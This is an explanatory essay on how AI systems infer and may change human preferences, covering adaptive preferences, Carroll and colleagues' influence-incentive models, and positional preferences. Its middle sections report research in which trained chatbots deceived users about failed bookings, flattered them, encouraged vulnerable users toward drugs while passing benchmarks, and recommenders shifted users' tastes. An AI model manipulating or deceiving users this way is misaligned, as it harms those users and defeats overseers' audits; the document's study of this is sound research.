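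Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, in addition to what they say they want. Nussbaum listed central capabilities, including bodily health, education and some control over one's surroundings. These are opportunities, so a robot that followed Nussbaum's list would offer a woman reading lessons without forcing her to take them. The robot would still be acting on a view of what is good for her that she may not share, and someone would have to decide what goes on the list.

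Some adaptation is harmless. Someone who loses the use of their legs may give up running, take up chess and become as happy as before. Treating their love of chess as a symptom of deprivation would be insulting, and probably wrong. To distinguish this from the widows' case, we need a test for when a change of preference is legitimate.

### Testing whether a change was legitimate

There is no settled test for which of a person's changing preferences should count. The main candidates depend on how the change happened, whether the person endorses it and what alternatives they had. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have written much about what changing values mean for rational choice but little about what they mean for autonomy.

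On the first approach, good information and reflection are acceptable causes of change, but deception, threats and drugs are not. Two of Pettigrew's cases show that other causes are harder to classify. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always wanted to face death without the comfort of religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, stands in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day on a trip to Rome and comes to believe in God. She has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest in hospital. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have changed, but that Bill's haven't and fear is pushing him to act against them.

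That reading of both cases seems plausible, but neither person reasoned their way to the request. If only reasoning counted, the test would reject Brenda's conversion, along with most people's taste in music and the love that parents develop for their children. If moving experiences count as well, we need to explain why terror at the approach of death isn't one. A robot at the bedside also couldn't tell the two cases apart from the request alone, because both people make the same one.

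Endorsement is easier to check, since the robot can ask. But if it asks afterwards, the change itself may have produced the approval. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a woman has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about age forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that is no reason to conceive now. Similarly, if Ana became a government loyalist, she would be glad of the change, but her approval wouldn't by itself justify it.

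The same difficulty affects nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steered approve of it later. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that when a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, they may approve only because of that change. Pettigrew drew on his weighted average of selves to look for another test.

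Asking beforehand avoids this problem but gives the earlier self a veto. The nobleman would have vetoed his later conservatism, and the greedy version of him would have vetoed his generosity. Requiring approval both before and after is safer. A man in Pettigrew's book takes everything seriously, wishes he were a little more frivolous and plans to spend time with a more frivolous friend. This rule would allow his change, but it would rule out Brenda's conversion, which she didn't expect. The rule also doesn't help someone whose preferences have adapted to hardship since childhood, because there was no earlier self with different preferences to object.

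The test of alternatives fits Elster's fox best. If someone gave the fox a ladder and it ate the grapes, it wanted them all along. A robot can run the same test by offering the woman the reading lessons and seeing whether she goes. But the chess player might well run again if a treatment made it possible, and that wouldn't show anything wrong with loving chess. The woman might also stay away because her husband would be angry or because, after forty years, she can't picture herself as someone who reads. So a preference that persists once an option becomes available may still have formed because the option was missing.

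Children are a problem for every version. Russell notes that newborns have nothing like an adult's preferences. He suggests that people acquire some of their preferences by a process resembling inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing preferences that would explain what those around them do. If he is right, a girl who grows up among women who always eat last could learn to prefer eating last without anyone deceiving or threatening her. She couldn't have consented beforehand, and as an adult she may well approve.

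Summing over selves doesn't solve this. An infant has no view about religion or careers, so nearly all the weight on those questions goes to the later selves. But the parents' choices determine who those later selves will be. The sum then favours whichever upbringing produces the most satisfied adult, and one way to do that is to teach a child to want very little.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which means adults should avoid closing off choices that children could later make for themselves. This gives parents, and any machine that helps them, a reason to teach a girl to read, whatever her family expects of her. This right can't settle every case, because keeping one option open often closes another. A child doesn't have time both to practise the violin for hours a day and to play outside with friends, and a future concert violinist usually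 has to start before being old enough to choose.

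## Will a machine that satisfies preferences also change them?

A machine rewarded for satisfying people, whether children or adults, can earn more reward by making them easier to satisfy. Suppose Ana scores each of her robot's dinners from 0 to 1. She likes varied home cooking, and the robot's attempts average 0.6. She gives instant noodles 0.2, but if the robot served them every night for a month, she would come to love them and give every later bowl a 1. Over a year, the robot would earn 365 × 0.6 = 219 points from home cooking, but 30 × 0.2 + 335 × 1 = 341 from noodles.

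The robot can learn to change Ana's tastes without being told to. Reinforcement learning tries out different behaviour and keeps whatever raises the total score, whether dinner got better or Ana changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why a recommender system, which chooses what people see on a platform, can score higher with some preferences than with others. There may be more content to suit those preferences, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

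### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Reinforcement learning usually represents a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable $\theta$ for anything about a person that affects their evaluations, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences. In their dynamic-reward decision process, an action $a_t$ changes the person along with the world, with probabilities

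$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Any step can therefore be scored by the preferences the person has at the time, or by ones they had earlier, will have later or might have had.

In the paper's main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original views.

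| | Machine does nothing | Machine shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value by Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Value by his preferences once converted | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the machine maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, each scored by his preferences at that moment. Leaving him alone for $H$ steps gives a total of $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, for a total of $100(H-1) - 100$. With two steps, leaving him alone gives the higher total, 20 compared with 0. With three, showing him conspiracy theories gives the higher total, 100 compared with 30, and with ten it gives 800 compared with 100. The original Bob would rather the machine never showed him this material, even if he somehow became a conspiracy theorist.

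Replacing −100 with a larger penalty, to reflect how terrible conversion is, would not solve the problem. If the first step scored −1,000, converting Bob would still give a higher total over thirteen or more steps. Bob could raise his objection in proportion to the number of steps, but then the converted Bob could raise his numbers too. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two Bobs could keep raising their numbers forever.

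The incentive can also come entirely from where someone sets the zero of the reward scale. In another of their examples, a person's original preferences value inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed preferences value them at 25 and 20. Both sets of preferences favour inaction at every step. Yet over ten steps, always doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then doing nothing earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Subtracting 20 from both of the changed values would not alter the person's choices, but it would remove the machine's gain from influencing them. The zero can't be inferred from choices, so a machine that has learned each reward function from choices could have an incentive to change people only because of an arbitrary number.

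A designer can always make $\theta$ part of the state and keep a single reward function, but must first decide whose evaluation counts at each step. The notation doesn't help with that decision. The obvious choice is to score each step by the preferences held at that step, but under that rule the machine converts Bob.

### Long and short horizons

To say that a machine has influenced someone, we need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way the person's preferences would have developed if the machine had always done nothing. An objective has an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it makes preferences develop differently from this baseline. The definition includes side effects, so an objective that only rewards acting at random would count if the random actions happened to change people's preferences.

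Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers processes with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions, in which one action changes the person permanently. If the machine can get a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, then beyond some horizon every policy that maximises the sum of momentary rewards will change the person. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every further step. In the noodle example, the robot loses 0.4 at each of 30 dinners and then gains 0.4 at each later one, so changing Ana's tastes yields a higher total reward if there are more than 60 dinners.

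Making the machine plan only a short way ahead prevents influence that takes many steps to bring about or to be rewarded, but some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will use it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a horizon long enough to account for the loss of trust may also be long enough for the system to learn to make people addicted. In one artificial case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the system benefits from influence at horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not at shorter or longer ones.

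It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that a model predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, without planning. But engineers retrain the model on sessions the recommender produced, so the model's predictions come to reflect what the recommender will show later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated rounds of recommending and retraining lead to the same behaviour as planning for the whole session.

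### Whose evaluation should count?

The machine could instead judge everything by the preferences a person has at the start, which would keep it from converting the original Bob. But if it starts with Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his old views, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because if the machine keeps him in that state, he will keep saying he wants to stay in it.

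Lock-in can affect harmless tastes too. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a player at first cares only about serving soup, but comes to enjoy preparing onions through practice. A robot that acts on the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the player's way to the onions, even when another onion would raise the team's score.

A machine that uses a person's initial preferences may not preserve them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man they call Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it, and his reward would be −10 at every step. But a poet's life has a high value under his initial preferences, so judged by them, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely,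 even though this destroys those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table describes what each one does in these and similar examples.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it encourages | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment judges that moment | Changing people so that they give higher scores | It converts Bob |
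| Final reward | The person at the end judges everything | Winning approval afterwards by any means | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges everything | Holding people to their first preferences | It keeps a converted Bob converted and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | At each moment, the person as they would have been without the machine | Serving preferences that the person may no longer have | It makes Derek a poet, and gives no credit for helping anyone develop better preferences |
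| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but their preferences must develop as they would have without the machine | Leaving people's preferences alone | It rules out good influence as well as bad, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now judges only the next step | Immediate approval | It uses clickbait and makes Derek a poet |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person judges everything | Whatever that version wants | Someone must choose the version, and serving it can still change the person, as it does Derek |
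| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become must do at least as well as without the machine | Only changes that no version minds | It often permits only inaction |

Several of these resemble methods already in use, though each comparison simplifies somewhat. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning collect clicks as they happen, so they approximately maximise real-time reward. RLHF is closer to final reward, because annotators judge a response after it has had its effect on them. A response can win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out something they would have disliked. Fitting a reward model once and then training a chatbot on it for long conversations is closer to initial reward. If a user of a therapy chatbot approved of his unhealthy habits of thought when the developers fitted the reward model, the chatbot would encourage them, even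 if he would have come to question them. Privileged reward includes proposals to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective in the table to avoid harming any version of the person. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

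where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ scored throughout by $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto-optimal for the different versions of the person. Each of the other seven objectives can lead to a policy that some version of the person thinks is worse than having no machine at all.

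For Bob, the only policy that passes is inaction. Under his original preferences, inaction is worth 100 over ten steps, while a policy that shows him conspiracy theories even once is worth −10, so the original Bob objects to it. In general, if one version of the person thinks inaction is strictly the best policy, no other policy passes.

The condition covers every $\theta$ that some policy could bring about, including those the machine could create only by manipulating a person. If a robot could turn Ana into someone who hated all help, that hypothetical Ana could veto all the help the real one wants. A designer could exclude such versions, but would then need some other way to decide which of Ana's possible selves are legitimate.

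### What training has produced so far

An incentive in a mathematical model doesn't show that real systems change people's preferences. A machine may be able to persuade people even if its training never rewarded persuasion. Training may also reward influence that doesn't change preferences, such as lying about a fact. A preference that shifts during a conversation may shift back the next day.

There is evidence that machines can influence people. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites studies in which simple changes to what a platform displayed affected users' behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF can lead a language model to mislead real annotators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. That experiment involved real people and training that rewarded the influence, but it changed the annotators' beliefs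 about which answers were correct rather than their preferences.

The 2022 paper used simulated users to test whether a recommender would learn through training to change people's preferences. Each user's tastes were a direction on a circle, and all the users started with similar tastes. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered several items and the user picked one. The user's tastes then shifted towards tastes the user expected the recommender to satisfy better, following a model from economics. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

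Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that planned for all ten steps with one that looked only one step ahead. They also trained a long-horizon recommender with a penalty for changing preferences. The table gives the total value of what users picked, scored by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences users had at the time | Preferences they started with | Preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
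| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving nearly all users to one part of the circle. What they chose there had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The one-step recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%.

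This is good evidence that ordinary training can find such a strategy when one exists. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the experiment so that manipulation would be rewarded. They also chose the rule by which users' tastes changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users' tastes change this way.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two turns and came from four settings:

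- In therapy conversations, users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage users who would reward encouragement.
- In booking conversations, a booking failed in a way the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that it had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
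- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

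When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Training had not rewarded this reasoning directly. Such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, so it isn't clear evidence of an intention to manipulate. But a developer who read the reasoning might find it reassuring.

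Most of what these chatbots learned to do did not involve changing preferences. Falsely confirming a booking changes what a user believes about it, and agreeing with a user's politics may change nothing. The advice setting comes closest to preference change, because the chatbot changed what users did. However, Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, since every user who made the harmful choice enjoyed it. They also found no significant increase in harm in conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable at that length, so this is weak evidence about long horizons.

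Something similar happened with real users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, using their thumbs-up ratings as part of the reward in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This case is more like clickbait than like Bob's, because the flattery pleased people immediately.

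The episode shows that feedback from real users can help push a widely used model towards influencing them badly, though several other changes contributed. It doesn't show that anybody's preferences changed. The later campaign to bring GPT-4o back doesn't settle this either, since users may have grown attached to it because it suited preferences they already had.

To detect a lasting change, researchers would have to measure what people want some time after they stop using an assistant, and compare this with what similar people who never used it want. Without a comparison group, researchers could mistake ordinary changes in preferences for the assistant's influence, since people in the HorizonBench surveys often changed their ratings within weeks with no assistant trying to change them.

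### Teachers and therapists

A maths teacher hopes that some pupils will come to love the subject, and a therapist may help a client stop wanting to drink. If we count every departure from how a person would have developed alone as harm, we have to object to both. Carroll and colleagues accept this point and write that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

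They illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she would want the nudges even at times when she was tired. These are exactly Bob's numbers. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. (Some would leave Diana alone too, because she may have a good reason for wanting to rest.)

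The description could in principle include the missing information, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are false or whether Diana would thank the trainer for the rest of her life. But a designer would have to know in advance which facts matter, and philosophers who have proposed tests for legitimate change disagree about that. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a general theory of how to do it.

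Teachers and therapists also work under different incentives. A therapist whose pay depended on a thumbs-up after every session would have much the same incentive as the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. Professional training, colleagues and the risk of losing a licence give therapists reasons to say what clients don't want to hear. Good therapy is therefore a strong objection to forbidding all influence, but it does little to justify rewarding a machine whenever the people it has influenced are pleased.

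### Penalties, permission and audits

The penalty in the recommender experiment works by comparing two scores. Let $u_t$ be a user's preferences at step $t$ under the recommender, let $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ be what they would have been under some baseline that the designers trust, and let $x_t$ be the item the user picks. The distance between the two developments is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

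where $x \cdot u$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with preferences $u$. If people like what they pick only because the recommender has changed them, $D$ is large. With random recommendations as the baseline, the long-horizon recommender had a distance of 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, and the penalty cut this to 5.28 − 4.57 = 0.71.

Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender, which nobody can observe on a platform that always has one. They aren't neutral, because in the simulation they made users' tastes drift towards the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured. A baseline is even harder to define for an assistant that someone has used every day since childhood. What would have happened without the machine may also be bad. If Ana was becoming dependent on alcohol before she got her robot, a robot that followed the baseline would be penalised for helping her want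 alcohol less.

The penalised recommender gave equal weight to the three scores in the table, so a policy had to do reasonably well by the user's current, initial and baseline preferences. This is sensible when a designer doesn't know which of them to trust. But it discourages any large change in preferences, so it is better suited to recommending videos than to teaching.

A machine could also ask people how they want to change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "second-order desire" for a desire to have or lose another desire, such as a smoker's desire to stop craving cigarettes. The dynamic-reward process can represent such desires only indirectly, because each reward function scores states and actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may be useful for reward functions to score changes from one $\theta$ to another as well. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's.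 On her sofa, Diana might say she doesn't want a nudge now but would like to become someone who enjoys exercise, whereas Bob would say he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist.

The robot could treat the answers as permission. If Ana asks for help to like vegetables more, the robot is allowed to serve them more often and learn which recipes help, but not to spend a month teaching her to love noodles. Treating her wish as permission is safer than adding it to the robot's score. If the robot scored points for satisfying her wishes about her own tastes, it could gain by changing those wishes, just as a robot scored on satisfying her tastes could gain by changing her tastes.

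The robot needs Ana's permission before it influences her, but binding it to her first answer forever would be another form of lock-in. A reasonable compromise would be for permissions to expire, and for someone other than the robot to ask her again after she has spent some time without it. But someone whose tastes a recommender has been shaping for ten years may have no earlier answer to go back to.

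Both remedies depend on somebody checking how a system affects people. A developer could estimate a recommender's effect before releasing it, and the 2022 paper trained a model on simulated users' past choices to do this. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated one without a penalty, putting the sum of its three scores at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. An auditor could reasonably use such estimates to compare systems, but shouldn't treat a passing score as proof of safety.

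Chatbots are harder to audit, because they can treat different people differently. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads the conversations of 100 users chosen at random has a 13% chance of including none of them. Standard tests are even less reliable, since their questions may contain none of the signs a chatbot uses to identify vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often hardly changed. The scores of the model trained with 2% vulnerable users were no different from the original model's.

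The usual precautions made some of this harmful behaviour harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety examples, as much as 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful but its benchmark scores improved. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

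The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI's standard evaluations and small user trials also missed the problem with GPT-4o. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because its results were good.

A specific test would probably have caught behaviour that obvious. For subtler influence, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's answers to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, especially those a judge has flagged. Only someone with access to the training data can do this. An outside auditor with only the finished model and a standard set of questions could have approved the chatbot that encouraged its most vulnerable users to take drugs.

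## What do preferences about relative position do to a total?

Even if a machine inferred Ana's preferences exactly and did nothing to change them, some could be relative, such as wanting a better car than Ben's or a salary above her colleagues' average.

The American social scientist Thorstein Veblen wrote about preferences for relative position in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), which made "conspicuous consumption" the standard term for spending that displays wealth. In the 1970s the British economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of a positional good, whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. Russell cites both writers when he lists open problems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. His examples of positional goods in *Human Compatible* include a car, a house, an Olympic medal, an education and an accent.

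People can want goods that depend on relative position without envying anyone. Suppose a town has ten houses with a sea view, which go to the ten highest bidders. If everyone's income doubles, the same ten people still get the houses. Ana has to be richer than the other bidders to get one, even if she has no feelings about them. She may also enjoy earning more than Ben for its own sake. A machine could help Ana get a house by finding more with a sea view, but it can't make Ana and Ben each earn more than the other.

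### Care, envy and pride in one formula

Russell gives a simple model of these feelings. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be Ana's and Ben's well-being, leaving aside how they feel about each other. Ana's utility is

$$U_A = w_A + C\,w_B - E\,(w_B - w_A) + P\,(w_A - w_B),$$

where $C$ measures how much she cares about Ben, $E$ how much she envies him and $P$ how proud she is of being ahead. Collecting the terms gives

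$$U_A = (1+E+P)\,w_A + (C-E-P)\,w_B.$$

Envy and pride therefore act as a negative weight on Ben's well-being. If together they exceed Ana's care for him, her utility rises when he becomes worse off, even if her own well-being stays the same. Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified. It applies both envy and pride whoever is ahead, so only the sum of $E$ and $P$ affects Ana's utility, and her choices could not show how much of that sum is envy and how much is pride.

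Care and envy can also mask each other. If $C$ is 0.5 and $E + P$ is 0.4, Ana's utility is $1.4w_A + 0.1w_B$. Dividing it by 1.4 gives $w_A + 0.07w_B$ and doesn't change her choices. Someone who cares very little about Ben and doesn't envy him at all would have the same utility. Russell says it is hard to tell these two people apart, but if the formula is right, their choices are identical.

Suppose the robot adds Ana's utility to Ben's, which has the same form. If their coefficients are equal, envy and pride cancel, because Ben loses as much by being behind as Ana gains by being ahead. The robot then ranks its options by $w_A + w_B$, as if neither compared themselves with the other.

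If only Ana has these feelings, they don't cancel. Say $E + P$ is 0.6 for her and neither cares about the other. Her utility is $1.6w_A - 0.6w_B$ and Ben's is $w_B$, so the total is $1.6w_A + 0.4w_B$. Ana's well-being counts four times as much as Ben's because only she is envious. If the robot is dividing its working hours between them, and each person's well-being is the square root of the hours they get, it gives Ana 16 times as many hours as Ben. Without her envy, it would have given them equal time.

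The size of this effect depends on the scale used for Ana's utility. Dividing her utility by 1.6 leaves her choices unchanged, but the total becomes $w_A + 0.625w_B$, and she gets only about 2.6 times as many hours as Ben. The designers can't tell from her behaviour which scale is right, so her advantage from envy depends on how they chose to compare people's utilities.

When many people envy the same person, an increase in that person's well-being can even lower the total. Suppose ten neighbours each envy Ben with a coefficient of 0.15, and there are no other feelings of this kind. Ben's well-being then has a weight of 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, so the robot can raise the total by making him worse off.

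Caring about someone also shifts weight towards that person. Suppose Ben has a $C$ of 0.5 and Ana is completely selfish, with no envy or pride on either side. The total is $1.5w_A + w_B$. With 13 hours to divide, the robot gives nine to Ana and four to Ben, so her well-being is 3 and his is 2. Ben's utility is his own well-being plus half of Ana's, which is 3.5, while Ana's utility is 3. Russell describes the same pattern, in which the nicer person ends up with less well-being but may be happier overall.

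His further claim that Ben would be at peace with this and would resist a transfer from Ana to himself doesn't generally hold. If the robot moved one hour from Ana to Ben, Ben's utility would rise to about 3.65. When the total is as high as possible, a very small transfer leaves it almost unchanged, so a transfer that makes selfish Ana worse off must make Ben better off, unless the robot already gives Ana everything. Adding up utilities therefore favours envious people over kind ones, and the kind ones may reasonably object.

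### When being ahead hurts too

Many people feel uncomfortable about having more than others. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model in which inequality hurts on both sides. For two people who receive amounts of money $x_i$ and $x_j$, person $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

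$\alpha$ is the utility the person loses for each pound they are behind, and $\beta$ is the utility they lose for each pound they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the reliability of someone's choices.) A negative $\beta$ would represent pride in being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people like being ahead, but leave them out because such people would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments they analyse.

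Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.3 for both Ana and Ben. The last column shows the total under Russell's formula if they have equal coefficients and don't care about each other.

| Ana's and Ben's money | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total | Total under Russell's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 4 | 8.2 | −0.8 | 7.4 | 14 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

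A robot that used Fehr and Schmidt's model would choose 6 and 6, although this leaves less money overall. A robot that used Russell's formula would choose 10 and 4.

In both models, when two people have the same coefficients, their total utility is the total amount of money minus $(\alpha + \beta)$ times the gap between them. Russell's envy and pride correspond to $\beta = -\alpha$, so $\alpha + \beta$ is zero and the gap doesn't affect the total. Envy and pride cancel only if being ahead pleases people exactly as much as being behind hurts them. If being behind hurts more, equality raises the total even among people who enjoy being ahead.

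The table also shows a less attractive result. If the robot can only leave Ana with £10 and Ben with £4, or leave them both with £4, it destroys six of Ana's pounds. Ben benefits only because the gap disappears. Fehr and Schmidt keep $\beta$ below 1 because they find it very implausible that anyone would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead. But a robot that adds up utilities will throw away the richer person's money when $\alpha + \beta$ is above 1.

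### A contest that neither person wants

Relative preferences can also mislead a machine about what people want for themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take an extra shift. Anyone who takes a shift gains 1 from consumption and loses 2 from having less leisure. If only one of them takes a shift, that person also gains 3 from moving ahead, and the other loses 3. The table gives Ana's result first and then Ben's.

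| | Ben rests | Ben works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana rests | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| Ana works | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Ana gains 2 by working, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. So both work and each ends up at −1, when each could have had 0 if neither worked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a machine looks at each person separately and describes the options only by consumption and leisure, Ana's decision to work seems to show that she values the consumption more. In the noisy choice model with a reliability of 1, a gain of 2 leads her to take the shift 88% of the time, so the machine infers that a shift is worth 2 to her. Without the change in rank, it is worth −1. The machine makes the same mistake about Ben. It might then find them more shifts, or take over the cooking so that they can work later. It expects each extra pair of shifts to add 4 to the total, but each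 pair subtracts 2.

Neither Ana nor Ben has made an error, so a better model of human mistakes wouldn't help. Watching them for longer would only make the machine more confident. It needs to learn how Ana ranks outcomes for both of them together, and could ask her, for instance, whether she would rather they both worked or both rested. It could also offer them an agreement under which neither takes the shift unless the other does. If they accept and then both rest, that is good evidence that they were working for relative position.

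The contest arises only if consumption affects rank more than leisure does. If Ana fell as far behind Ben in leisure as she moved ahead in consumption, she would have no reason to take the shift. Russell notes that people usually feel envy and pride about visible things such as status and possessions, while the hard work behind them may be out of sight. For example, Ana sees Ben's new car but not the evenings he worked late to buy it. Russell says this can lead to the self-defeating behaviour known as "keeping up with the Joneses".

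UCLA Anderson Review describes survey evidence that visibility matters. The researchers estimated that privately knowing of one's own success was at most 19.3% as important to people as having others know about it. On average, respondents would accept a grade one point lower if other people thought it was one point higher.

### How much do people care about being ahead?

In the late 1990s Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent had twice as much as other people. In the other, the respondent had twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. Harvard Magazine reports that when the question was about income, 48% chose the first world, which meant they said they would give up half of their income to be ahead.

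*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a larger survey, of 1,552 people in Germany, that asked similar questions and found less interest in being ahead. Respondents were asked whether they would rather have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the smaller income that put them ahead. The figure was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. For their own child's IQ, more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the amounts and samples differed and the German one let people say they had no preference.

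Respondents might have worried that they couldn't afford a house in a world of richer people. The German survey tried to rule this out by stating that prices were the same in both worlds. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage in income, which suggests that the answers reflect a concern about standing. But the choices were hypothetical, and respondents who picked the first world didn't have to face everyone else, who would each have €4,000 a month less as a result.

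The lower figure for leisure fits the contest over shifts, in which people give up something less positional for something more positional. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects later surveys, reports a similar result from a random sample in Sweden, in which income and cars were highly positional but leisure and car safety were not.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects this kind of survey evidence. It argues that answers depend on how researchers construct the survey and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income rather than relative income. The criticism of surveys is fair, but actual choices are hard to interpret because the same choice can raise both. A person who takes an extra shift gets more real income and a higher rank, so the choice doesn't show which one they wanted.

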